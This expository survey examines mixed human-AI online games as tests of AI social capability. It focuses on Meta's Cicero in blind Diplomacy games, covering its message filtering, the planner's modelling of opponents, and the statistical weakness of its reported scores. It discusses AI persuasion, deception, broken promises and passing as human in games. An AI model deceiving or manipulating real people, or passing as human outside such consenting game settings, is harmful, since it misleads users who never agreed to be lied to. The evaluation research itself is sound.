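# Mixed human-AI online games as a test of social and strategic capability

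## What these games are and the terms needed to judge them

In mixed human-AI online games, people and AI systems play together over the internet in real time. Researchers run them to learn how well an AI system can predict what people will do, win them over, lie to them or pass for one of them.

A typical case is Cicero, a program that played 40 games in a league for the board game Diplomacy on the website webDiplomacy in 2022. Each game had seven players, the site hid all usernames, and each round of negotiation lasted five minutes. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives an illustrative exchange between Cicero, playing Austria, and a person playing Italy. Austria suggests that Italy support an Austrian army into Bohemia so that both can grow quickly. Italy asks for help into Bulgaria in return, and Austria agrees.

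A live mixed game runs in real time and has at least one AI player and at least one human player. The same program can be tested more cheaply without human players. A static benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or transcripts, such as short stories about a character who holds a false belief, and nobody responds to the model. In self-play, a program trains or competes against copies of itself. In a program-only tournament, every player is an AI system, usually from rival teams. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participants of a 2025 competition, describes one with 944 programs from 76 teams.

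Human participants are slow, expensive and inconsistent, so a test needs a reason to include them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) gives one for tests of manipulation. An attempt at manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's mind, so a test without people can record attempts but not successes. Simulated users help only as far as they resemble real ones. This argument is strong for games of persuasion but much weaker for purely tactical games, where a good program makes a good opponent.

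### The rules

Diplomacy gives each of seven players one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The supplement to the Cicero paper (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the full rules. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres that determine how many armies and fleets a player can keep. A player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Each main turn begins with private one-to-one conversations, in which players propose attacks, make non-binding promises of truces and speculate about third parties. All seven then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to an adjacent region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Equal strength usually results in a standoff, so a player can make very little progress alone. Players can support each other's units, and much of their conversation is about getting that support.

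Outright wins are rare. When nobody wins outright, a scoring rule divides the points. Cicero's league used the sum of squares, in which a player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the total of all the players' squares. If two players are eliminated and the others finish with 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, the squares add up to 300. The leader's share is 144, which gives a score of 48% for just over a third of the centres. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, about 14.3%. In the "no-press" variant, players cannot send messages and can signal only through their moves.

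Mafia, also known as Werewolf, is a social deduction game in which some players have secret roles and the others must find them through talk and votes. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) ran the game as a group chat, with two or three players as mafia and the rest as bystanders. Only the mafia know who is who. Each day, everyone argues and votes one player out. Each night, the mafia confer alone and choose a bystander to eliminate. The bystanders win by voting out all the mafia, and the mafia win once they outnumber the bystanders. Some versions add a detective or a doctor with special powers. The *Time to Talk* chat had no fixed turns, so players also had to decide when to speak, and saying too little or too much can look suspicious.

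Avalon belongs to the same family but gives players more hard evidence. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-player version with four Good players and two Evil players, who know each other's roles. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes a party for a "quest", with two, three, four, three and then four members. Everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. If a majority approves, the party members vote secretly on the quest, and a single vote for failure makes it fail. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed quests or five rejected parties in a row. This version leaves out the full game's special roles, such as Merlin.

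Some of the detective work in Avalon is pure logic. Rahimirad and colleagues give the example of five players, two of them Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does a quest by Carol and Dave. Each failed party must contain an Evil player, and there are only two, so Eve is Good no matter what anyone says about her. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong. A player can work it out without understanding people, so a win at Avalon may not demonstrate social intelligence.

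The Turing test is also a game. In the three-party form that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine, and each of these two witnesses tries to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave their interrogators a split screen and five minutes. A two-party form, which is easier for the machine, has one witness, and the interrogator decides whether it is a person. The interrogator can compare that witness only with their own idea of how people talk, and one inclined to call everyone human will pass every machine. With two witnesses, the interrogator has a real person for comparison and knows that exactly one is a machine, so an interrogator who guesses at random will pick the machine as the human half the time.

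### Why allies change the test

Chess, Go and two-player poker are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. They have made people familiar with the idea that a program can become unbeatable by playing against itself, and a theorem supports that idea for games of this kind.

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Suppose a program plays its equilibrium strategy p against an opponent whose equilibrium strategy is q, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent cannot gain by switching from q, so the switch cannot leave the program worse off. If the game is balanced and u is the program's average winnings, then u(p, y) ≥ u(p, q) = 0 for every opposing strategy y. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with Rock-Paper-Scissors,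 where choosing each option a third of the time guarantees at least a tie on average. The program needs to know nothing about the opponent, and given enough computing power, self-play can find such a strategy without any record of how people play.

The proof fails when a third player is added. A player who departs from the equilibrium still gains nothing, but the departure can hurt the program and benefit the third player. Players may also choose different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly. If each player works out a different one, they can end up unevenly spaced even though each calculated correctly.

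The dividing line is therefore not whether a game is zero-sum. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that seven-player Diplomacy is also zero-sum. Their program, DORA, learned the variant without messages purely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria. In the full game, a single DORA did poorly among six programs that had learned from human games, and a single one of those programs did extremely badly among six DORAs. DORA had learned to play well with players like itself. Because the human-like opponents were programs, the experiment shows only indirectly that human conventions matter.

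Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a program training from scratch, with a free channel for messages, would almost certainly not arrive at English. More computing power would not change that, because nothing in the rules favours English over a private code. They addressed the problem by keeping self-play close to a model of human play. They tested the resulting program in a 200-game tournament without messages, with one program and six anonymous people in each game. Two versions of it had the highest average scores among all players who played more than two games.

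Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker with a strategy that came from self-play, even though no theorem guaranteed that the strategy would succeed. The Cicero team suggest that this worked because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Whether players need each other's help therefore seems the most useful distinction between games. When they do, success depends on what the other players expect, and a test without people can fail to measure this.

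### Which ability is on trial

A win can come from tactics, meaning good moves given what the others will probably do. It can also come from reading the others, which means working out their roles and plans from what they say and do. Or the winner may have persuaded people, deceived them or, for a program, passed as human. The games mix these in very different proportions. No-press Diplomacy removes conversation, leaving only tactics and reading the others. The program that Rahimirad and colleagues built for Avalon only ever played Good, so its wins are evidence of how well it spots liars but offer little evidence of how well it lies. The Turing test involves almost no tactics in the board-game sense.

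Persuasion is a neutral term for getting someone to do or believe what they otherwise would not, by any communicative means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, but not coercion, which works by threats and similar means. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that works covertly or by deception. According to the paper, it does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to reduce the quality of someone's decision.

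Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it has to be covert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, but El-Sayed and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Klenk, who offers counterexamples. Their own account allows for such cases, since it includes playing on emotions that the target knows they are feeling. They also concede that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice, because real conversations contain both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

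Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and Akbulut and colleagues both class deception as a special case of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give a definition they consider widely shared, in which a deceiver intends someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. The deceiver's words may themselves be true.

In Diplomacy, if Austria truthfully explains to Italy why a joint attack on Turkey would benefit Italy, that is rational persuasion, even if Austria would gain more. If Austria promises Italy support while planning to invade, that is deception. If Austria makes the promise in good faith, then hears a better offer from Russia and changes its orders, that is a broken commitment, meaning that a player promised a move and didn't make it, but Austria didn't lie when it made the promise. The orders can look identical in the last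 two cases, so lies can't be counted by counting broken commitments.

The same problem affects successes. If Italy does what Austria asked, we can't tell from the move alone whether Austria persuaded Italy with reasons, tricked it, or asked for something it already planned to do. Akbulut and colleagues faced a similar problem in their experiments outside games. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because reasons and tricks may both contribute to changing someone's mind.

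Passing as human is also a form of deception, and Jones and Bergen treat it as one, because the machine makes someone falsely believe it is a real person. How hard this is depends heavily on whether anyone is checking for machines.

### Blind and disclosed trials

A trial is blind if the human players do not know that their particular game includes an AI system, and disclosed if they know that it does or may.

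Cicero's league games were blind, though not perfectly. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell players about the program in their own games until the study was over. Brown and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about it to try to identify it and then favour or shun it. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players said they had tried to find the program so they could attack it. Rahimirad and colleagues also ran their Avalon games blind.

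Eckhaus and colleagues, by contrast, told their Mafia players that one participant was an AI agent and withheld only its character's name. Participants in a Turing test also have to be told about the machine, since their task is to identify it.

What players are told about the AI affects what a result can show. A program that goes unnoticed for an evening of blind Diplomacy has fooled people who were concentrating on the game, whereas passing a Turing test means fooling someone who was looking for a machine. Disclosure can also change the score, because in a game of alliances the other players can refuse to work with a suspected machine.

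### From a score to a forecast

If a program finishes near the top of a league, concluding that it is good at handling people takes several inferences, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Judging a result starts with the player pool, which means both the people the program could have met and those it did meet. Beating beginners doesn't show that a program can beat experts, and the pool can change during a study. If strong players stay away or annoyed players leave, the result has a selection effect, a distortion caused by who entered, stayed or left. The score also needs checking, because it depends on the scoring rule and the number of games as well as on the play.

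Judging a score also requires knowing what caused it. In the Mafia contest of the MINDGAMES competition, some programs made so many invalid moves that the rankings partly reflected who survived other players' errors, which a program could do without persuading anyone. The causes are harder to separate when people play, because a strong position on the board also makes a player's proposals more attractive.

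Human players may also spot the program, gang up on it or learn its habits over repeated games, so a score from first encounters does not show how well it would do in later ones.

The last inference is from results in the game to what will happen outside it. This depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and stakes other than those tested. Diplomacy players join a game in which everyone expects some lying, and the most they can lose by believing a false promise is a position on a map. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about their savings has not agreed to be lied to and can lose much more.

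## How an anonymous Diplomacy league produced a score for Cicero

Meta built Cicero and documented its trial more fully than anyone else has documented a live mixed game. Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, its researchers entered the program in an online Diplomacy league that converted positions on the map into percentage scores. Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its human opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), reported this as more than double the average human score.

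### Turning plans into messages

In Cicero, a planner picks the moves and a separate language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the messages. The team took a model trained on internet text and trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. The league ran on the same site, so Cicero had learned to negotiate from the community it would play against.

A model that only imitated those messages would produce plausible Diplomacy chat with no plan behind it. Brown and colleagues therefore attached an "intent" to every message, a list of moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. If the intent has England landing an army in Belgium with French support, the model generates a message requesting France's support. If the planner changes the intent, the message changes too.

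To train the model this way, the team needed intents for millions of old messages, but the game records contain only the moves that players finally made. Those moves are a poor guide to intent because a player may have lied or changed their mind after writing. The team therefore trained another model to infer what the two players would do if the conversation stopped at a given message. They removed the 5% of turns where lying looked most likely, based on how probable it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint like "you lied to me last turn". They also added a fictitious ending to each conversation, in which both players confirm their orders. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the content of the message 97% of the time, up from 77% for a simpler version.

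During a game, the planner supplies the intent. Cicero's half is its current plan, so the program does not set out to lie. For the other player's half, the planner picks the plausible move that would help Cicero most. It recalculates after every message sent or received, and Cicero plays its latest plan at the end of the turn. Cicero can therefore break a promise without having lied, if the promise matched its plan when sent but the plan changed in the few minutes before it submitted its orders.

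Intents improved the messages. Two expert players rated samples from 126 positions and judged 37% of the messages from the model given intents to be notably better than an average person's, compared with 21% for a model that saw neither the intents nor the board. The experts co-authored the paper, but they did not know which model had written each message.

### Predicting the other players

The planner has to predict what six people will do. An obvious method is to train a model on past games to imitate human players, predicting their moves from the board and the conversation. The supplement gives an example of how this goes wrong. In one position, an imitation model gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model's probability for Belgium rose to 85%.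 In the training games, people mostly send thanks like this after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one. Anyone could have manipulated a program that relied on such predictions by thanking it for concessions it never made.

Cicero's remedy is an algorithm called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced for games without conversation. It assumes that people play roughly as people usually do, but also that they want to do well. Each player i tries to maximise

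Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, the probability of choosing each possible set of orders, and π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies. The player's expected score if all seven players follow those policies is uᵢ. The "anchor" τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction, which takes the conversation into account. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the anchor. It is the sum, over all sets of orders a, of πᵢ(a) log[πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)], which is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours orders that people rarely give. The weight λ sets how strongly the player is penalised for departing from the anchor. When λ is very large, the prediction is pure imitation, and when it is near zero, the player does whatever scores best.

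If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score from orders a. Suppose the imitation model thinks England will retreat with 90% probability and attack with 10%, but attacking is worth 5 percentage points more to England. With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack barely moves, to 12%. At 0.03 it rises to 37%, and at 0.001 an attack is practically certain. Nobody knows which λ fits a particular stranger, so Cicero draws from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, with some adjustments for the state of the game.

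England's and France's best orders depend on each other, so the algorithm repeatedly updates its prediction for each country using its prediction for the other, and averages the results. Cicero does this separately for each opponent, since Italy cannot react to a conversation between Austria and Turkey that it never saw.

Cicero chooses the orders with the highest total of expected score and a small bonus for fitting the conversation. The bonus is weighted by λ, which is set to 0.003. If the imitation model rates one set of orders ten times as likely as another, the likelier set's bonus is larger by 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of score. Cicero will still choose the less likely set if its expected score is higher by more than that. So the conversation affects Cicero's predictions of other players much more than its choice of its own orders.

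The planner evaluates whether a promised move would be good for the player who promised it, and whether relying on that promise would be too risky for Cicero. It has no separate test for whether an incoming message is a lie. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. England accepts, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back its fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

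The expected scores come from self-play, with a penalty that keeps the practice games close to human play. The team did not simulate conversations in those games, which would have taken a huge amount of computation. Instead, they relied on records of human moves, which already reflect what players had agreed in private.

Jacob and colleagues had tested piKL in Diplomacy without messages. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitation programs. Search without the anchor also scored well but predicted human moves poorly. This is decent evidence that the anchor keeps search close to human play when players can't send messages, but the tests didn't measure how well piKL predicts people who are also talking.

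### What the filters removed

Cicero's language model made many mistakes, but filters stopped most of them from reaching players. Sixteen classifiers, each trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53% of the candidate messages in the league games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, for instance by contradicting them. Simpler rules blocked verbatim repeats, strings of very short replies, and words like "timezone" and "internet", which tended to lead the model to invent details about a personal life.

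One of Cicero's filters assessed the strategic effect of messages. For up to eight candidates, Cicero estimated how each would change the recipient's next move and how that would affect its own expected score. When the differences were large enough to matter, it discarded the worst three and chose at random from the rest. The team deliberately did not have it pick the most effective message. Experts preferred the surviving messages 62% of the time. This filter is the part of Cicero that comes closest to choosing words for their effect on a listener, but it mainly prevents blunders, such as telling a neighbour about a planned attack.

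Some errors still got through. In a test game against one of the authors, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy pointed out that Austria had suggested it.

### Forty games in eight weeks

The league played "blitz" Diplomacy, a fast format with five-minute negotiation turns. Games ended after eight game years, at the end of 1908, and lasted no more than two hours. All 40 of Cicero's games were blind and had hidden usernames. It played against 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

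Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, a figure Meta AI also reports. With 16 negotiation periods per game, two in each of eight years, it sent roughly eight messages per period, or a little more than one to each opponent. These were short exchanges about the next move, with little room for long bargaining.

To keep up even this pace, the team gave each of the six conversations its own machine with eight graphics processors, and used another machine to update the orders. Most replies went out within 15 to 30 seconds. A human player has to divide the same five minutes among six conversations and the map, so the format probably gave Cicero an advantage that has little to do with how well it negotiates. But the time limit also restricted Cicero's planning. The team let the planner work only on the current turn and used plain imitation to fill in the later moves that a message might mention.

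The league also included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. Players could enter up to six games, and their best three counted. This rule favours people who play more, because they can discard their worst results. Only six participants played five or more games. The tournament win therefore adds little evidence beyond the average over all 40 games.

### From supply centres to a percentage

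An outright win would have scored 100%, with nothing for anyone else. In every other game, the sum-of-squares rule gave a player i who finished with cᵢ centres a score of

sᵢ = cᵢ² / Σⱼ cⱼ²

where the sum runs over all seven players. Take a game that ends with 12, 8, 6, 5, 3, 0 and 0 centres. The squares are 144, 64, 36, 25, 9, 0 and 0, which add up to 278. The scores are therefore about 52%, 23%, 13%, 9% and 3%, with nothing for the two players who lost everything.

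Squaring makes a centre worth more to a player who already has many. If the leader takes one more from the player in second place, the leader's score rises from 52% to 59%. Taking it from the weakest player would raise the score only to 57%. A player with three centres who takes one from the leader gains only about 3 points. A good score therefore depends on getting ahead and keeping the remaining centres evenly split among the rivals, which takes both diplomacy and knowledge of the scoring rule.

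An average of these scores doesn't show how they varied from game to game. Cicero's 25.8% could have come from ten outright wins and thirty games with next to nothing, or from a long run of second places. According to the supplement, opponents almost never eliminated Cicero early, which suggests its results were fairly steady.

### One number reported as two

The comparison between 25.8% and 12.4% looks like two measurements. But the seven scores in a game always add up to 100%. Once we know that Cicero averaged 25.8%, the other six players must have averaged

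(100 − 25.8) / 6 = 12.4

whoever they were and however well they played. The 12.4% carries no extra information about them. It is also an average over the 240 human seats in those games, so a regular player counts many times in it.

Comparing Cicero's score with the average of the other players makes the gap look larger, because each point Cicero gains lowers that average. The equal share of 14.3% is the useful baseline, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that, which is still a strong result.

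The "more than double" claim is also fragile. A player scores more than twice the average of the other six whenever its own score exceeds 25%, and Cicero's average was 0.8 points above that. Over 40 games, this margin totals about 33 points, so one worse result, such as 19% instead of 52%, would have been enough to make the claim false.

### How uncertain the average is

Diplomacy scores vary wildly from one game to the next, and 40 games are not many. The usual measure of the resulting uncertainty is the standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically change if someone could rerun the whole set of games. With scores x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, it is

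SE = s/√n, where s² = Σ(xₖ − x̄)²/(n − 1)

Here s is the spread of the individual scores. Brown and colleagues report no standard error for the 25.8%, but their earlier work allows a rough guess. Bakhtin and colleagues report that their best program averaged 27% in the no-press tournament, with a standard error of 4 points over 50 games, which implies that s was about 28 points per game. Cicero's simulated matches against other programs imply nearly the same value.

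If the league games varied as much, the standard error over 40 games would be 28/√40, or about 4.5 points, and the 95% range would run from about 17% to 35%. The equal share of 14.3% is roughly two and a half standard errors below Cicero's average, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the result. The 25% needed for "more than double" is well inside the range, so 40 games are too few to tell whether Cicero's long-run average is above or below it.

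Even that range is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the standard method usually understates uncertainty badly in small tests of language models. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, but averages of only a few may not. They were writing about sets of test questions, but the method seems at least as poorly suited to 40 lopsided Diplomacy scores.

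The formula also assumes that the games are independent, and they were not. There were 240 human seats and only 82 people, so the average opponent filled about three. If one regular is a pushover, or tends to attack whoever sits next door, every game with that person shifts in the same direction. Hiding the usernames doesn't help with this, because a weak player is still weak when anonymous. With an average correlation ρ between games, the standard error becomes

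SE = (s/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a small correlation matters because there are so many pairs of games. For illustration, a ρ of 0.02 would raise the standard error from 4.5 to about 6 points, which would put Cicero a little under two standard errors above an equal share. That would still be decent, but no longer overwhelming, evidence that Cicero was better than its typical opponent.

Question sets have the same problem when several questions refer to one text. Anthropic, an AI company, recommends treating such questions as a cluster, and has found that the corrected standard errors on popular tests can be over three times as large as those calculated as if the questions were independent. Diplomacy games are harder to sort into clusters. Each has six opponents, so one game may share a player with a second game, which shares a different player with a third. An analyst could instead resample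 the people, or fit a model that estimates each person's strength.

How to interpret the score also depends on what population the 40 games represent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. For Cicero, that population could be more games with the same league players, or games with Diplomacy players in general. Generalizing to all Diplomacy players requires much more caution, since the only evidence comes from 82 people in one league.

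The same research group had been more careful in its no-press tournament. Bakhtin and colleagues published standard errors and a rating that adjusted for opponents' strength and for the country each player drew, since some countries are easier to play. They also warned that their results did not conclusively show that the program was better than the best humans. The Cicero paper reports a comparable number of games and should have included the same warning.

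### What short turns hide

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the blitz format helped Cicero. It sometimes contradicted its own plans or misread the board, and they suspect that players overlooked this because they were in a hurry and because people make similar mistakes. They expect slower formats to be harder for a program because players negotiate in more depth. With a day per turn instead of five minutes, an opponent could reread the whole conversation and ask why an earlier promise didn't match later orders.

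They also describe limits in Cicero's design that matter less when turns are short. Cicero judged messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves, not by how they might build up or damage a relationship over the rest of the game. Because an intent is just a list of moves, the planner could not direct the language model to ask a probing question, explain a decision or reveal information at the right moment. Cicero might still do any of these by imitation, without planning to.

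Meta's announcement went further, calling Cicero so effective at negotiating that people often preferred working with it to working with other humans. The league average can't support that claim because it combines the effects of moves and messages in one figure. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) later pointed out that the original work left it unclear whether Cicero won through language or strategy.

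## How the pool of opponents shapes the result

Cicero averaged 25.8% against a particular group of people, and it would have scored differently against others. The makeup of that group depends on who joins the study, who gets matched with the program, who comes back for another game and who quits. Each of these can cause a selection effect even if no one does anything wrong.

In a question session on Reddit, the Cicero team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that members of the online Diplomacy community had organized the league. Its players were a mix of newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments. One participant, a self-described bad player who had done better than Cicero in two games out of three, agreed in the same thread that skill ranged widely, but doubted that anyone at the very top of the hobby had taken part and pointed out that the league used a new and niche variant.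 The players' results are better evidence of the field's strength than one anonymous comment.

### The 82 people who met Cicero

Brown and colleagues list the average score and number of games for every person who played with Cicero. Of the 82 people, 37 played one game with it, 27 played two to four, and 18 played at least five. Those 18 people, fewer than a quarter of the total, filled 129 of the 240 human seats, or just over half.

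Cicero came 10th of 83 by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game with it, as had 13 of the 14 people who scored zero. One-game records are common at both ends of the list because there are no other games to balance out an unusually good or bad result. A mediocre player can score 49% in one good game or nothing in one bad game, but is unlikely to average either over eleven games.

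Requiring a minimum number of games removes most of these flukes:

| Minimum games with Cicero | Players, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Rank as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

The Cicero team correctly reported that the program was in the top 10% of participants with more than one game, and second of the 19 with at least five. Cicero's relative position hardly changes as the minimum number of games rises, because the list shrinks almost as fast as its rank improves from 10th to 2nd. Excluding one-game records is reasonable, but "top 10%" is not very informative, since whether Cicero qualifies depends on the cut-off.

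The list also includes only games with Cicero in them, so someone with one game on it may have played many others in the league, and the 37 people who played Cicero once did not necessarily quit. Every person on the list had Cicero as one of six opponents, while Cicero faced only people. If Cicero was better than the average player, the people had slightly harder games than it did.

### Pulling short records towards the average

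A cut-off is a crude tool. It discards the results of 37 people, then treats an average over five games as being as solid as one over 40. Shrinkage keeps everyone, but pulls each average towards the mean of the group, and pulls harder on short records:

shrunk score = (n·x + k·m)/(n + k)

Here n is the player's number of games, x is their average score, and m is the group mean, for which we can use the 12.4% average of the human seats. The constant k sets how strongly x is pulled toward m, as if every player had played k extra games with exactly average results.

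Suppose each player's scores vary from game to game with standard deviation s, the players' true averages vary around m with standard deviation t, and both follow bell curves. The formula above then gives the best estimate of a player's true average when k = s²/t², so k should be larger when luck affects scores more relative to skill.

If k = 10, for example, the person who scored 49.2% in a single game drops to (49.2 + 124)/11, or about 15.7%, and someone who scored zero in a single game rises to 11.3%. Cicero's average covers 40 games, so it drops only from 25.8% to 23.1%. One person's average of 35.05% over 11 games shrinks to 24.3%, which is still ahead of Cicero, so Cicero comes second of 83.

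This ranking is fairly robust, since Cicero comes second to that same person for any k between about 2 and 14, and first if k is larger. The list can also be used to estimate k roughly. The scores of the one-game players have a standard deviation of about 16 points. The averages of the 18 regulars have a standard deviation of about 9, and luck alone would produce about 6. That leaves √(9² − 6²), or about 6.7 points, for real differences in skill, which makes k about (16/6.7)², or between 5 and 6. With only 18 people this estimate is very rough, but it puts the person with 11 games ahead of Cicero. Cicero was probably among the strongest players in this league, and at least one human opponent may well have been better.

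Bakhtin and colleagues applied shrinkage to the ratings in their no-press tournament. Two people had higher raw averages than the best two programs, but one had played only two games and the other only one. After adjustments for opponents and countries, a person who averaged 25% over 13 games ranked above a program that averaged 26% over 50.

### Why regulars looked stronger

In the Cicero games, the regulars' average score was 14.4% per game, compared with 10.7% for people who played against Cicero once and 9.6% for people who played against it two to four times. Cicero's own score must therefore have depended on how many regulars were in each game.

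A rough estimate of the effect assumes that each player has a fixed strength and takes a proportional share of the points. Against six regulars with the average score of 14.4%, Cicero would have scored 25.8/(25.8 + 6 × 14.4), or about 23%. Against six of the others, who averaged 10.0%, it would have scored about 30%. This model simplifies real Diplomacy, but the gap of 7 points for the same program is larger than the standard error of about 4.5 points estimated earlier for the 40 games.

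The regulars may have been better players, or they may have improved with practice. But the gap could also appear among equally skilled players if people leave after a bad game. Suppose every player has a 50% chance of scoring 30% in each game and a 50% chance of scoring zero, and leaves after their first zero. Players who leave after one game average 0%, those who leave after two average 15%, and those who leave after four average 22.5%.

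Something like this may have happened in the Cicero league, but it can't be the full explanation. Six of the seven players with the highest averages had one good game with Cicero and didn't play it again.

### Why a rating does not carry over to another pool

The seven scores in a Diplomacy game average 14.3% whether the players are beginners or world champions. Rating systems try to do better by taking the opponents' strength into account. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated Rᵢ should score on average

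q = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

against an opponent rated Rⱼ, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. After a game with actual score S, the player's new rating is Rᵢ + K(S − q), where K controls how fast ratings move.

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore measures a player's position within a pool, not an absolute level of skill, and ratings don't change if everyone improves equally.

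In chess, the same rating seems to have come to represent stronger play. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023. Stronger players draw more often, and the share of draws rose from about 24% before the Covid pandemic to about 28% afterwards, yet the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Judging by draws, a rating of 2000 after the pandemic corresponded to 2144 before it. The economists suspect that better chess software, freely available from late 2020, improved players at all levels, though they had no data on how people prepared. If they are right, an unchanged program rated 2144 in 2019 could have fallen to around 2000 a few years later.

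Pools can also differ at the same time on the same website. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had a chess network play on Lichess, where its rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. If two players' ratings were that far apart, the Elo formula would predict a 97% score for the stronger one. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. First, people resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to fail to convert a win. Second, people and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not share a scale. Third, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

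A rating on a human site can also be based on few games against humans. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a model with a Lichess blitz rating of 1493, better than 51% of the site's players. That rating came from 55 games, of which only about seven (13%) were against people. In a variant called Horde, people made up 76% of the same model's opponents. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which surveys how researchers rate chess-playing language models, concludes that the ratings can't be fairly compared across papers or with ratings on sites like Lichess.

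Ratings are still useful for predicting the next game within a pool. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo predicts results well even in games that violate its assumptions, at least while players have each played relatively few games. This finding doesn't help with comparing two pools that rarely play each other.

### AlphaStar on a public ladder

In 2019 DeepMind tested its program AlphaStar against an existing pool of opponents, the players on the publisher's online ladder for StarCraft II, a real-time war game. The matches were one-on-one, with no allies or negotiation, so they did not measure social skill. The trial is still worth studying for how it dealt with opponents.

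*DeepMind Research on Ladder*, Blizzard's notice to players, explains that players on the European ladder could opt in through a pop-up window. The normal matchmaking system might then pair them with AlphaStar. Individual matches were blind, because players who had opted in knew they might face AlphaStar but not in which match. Wins and losses counted towards their rating as usual, which gave them a reason to play properly.

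A win rate from a ladder means little without the ratings, because matchmaking systems give good players good opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each of the game's three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. It won 25 games as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg, with ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 respectively. The Terran and Zerg versions won equally often, but their ratings differed by 213 points because the Terran version had faced stronger opponents.

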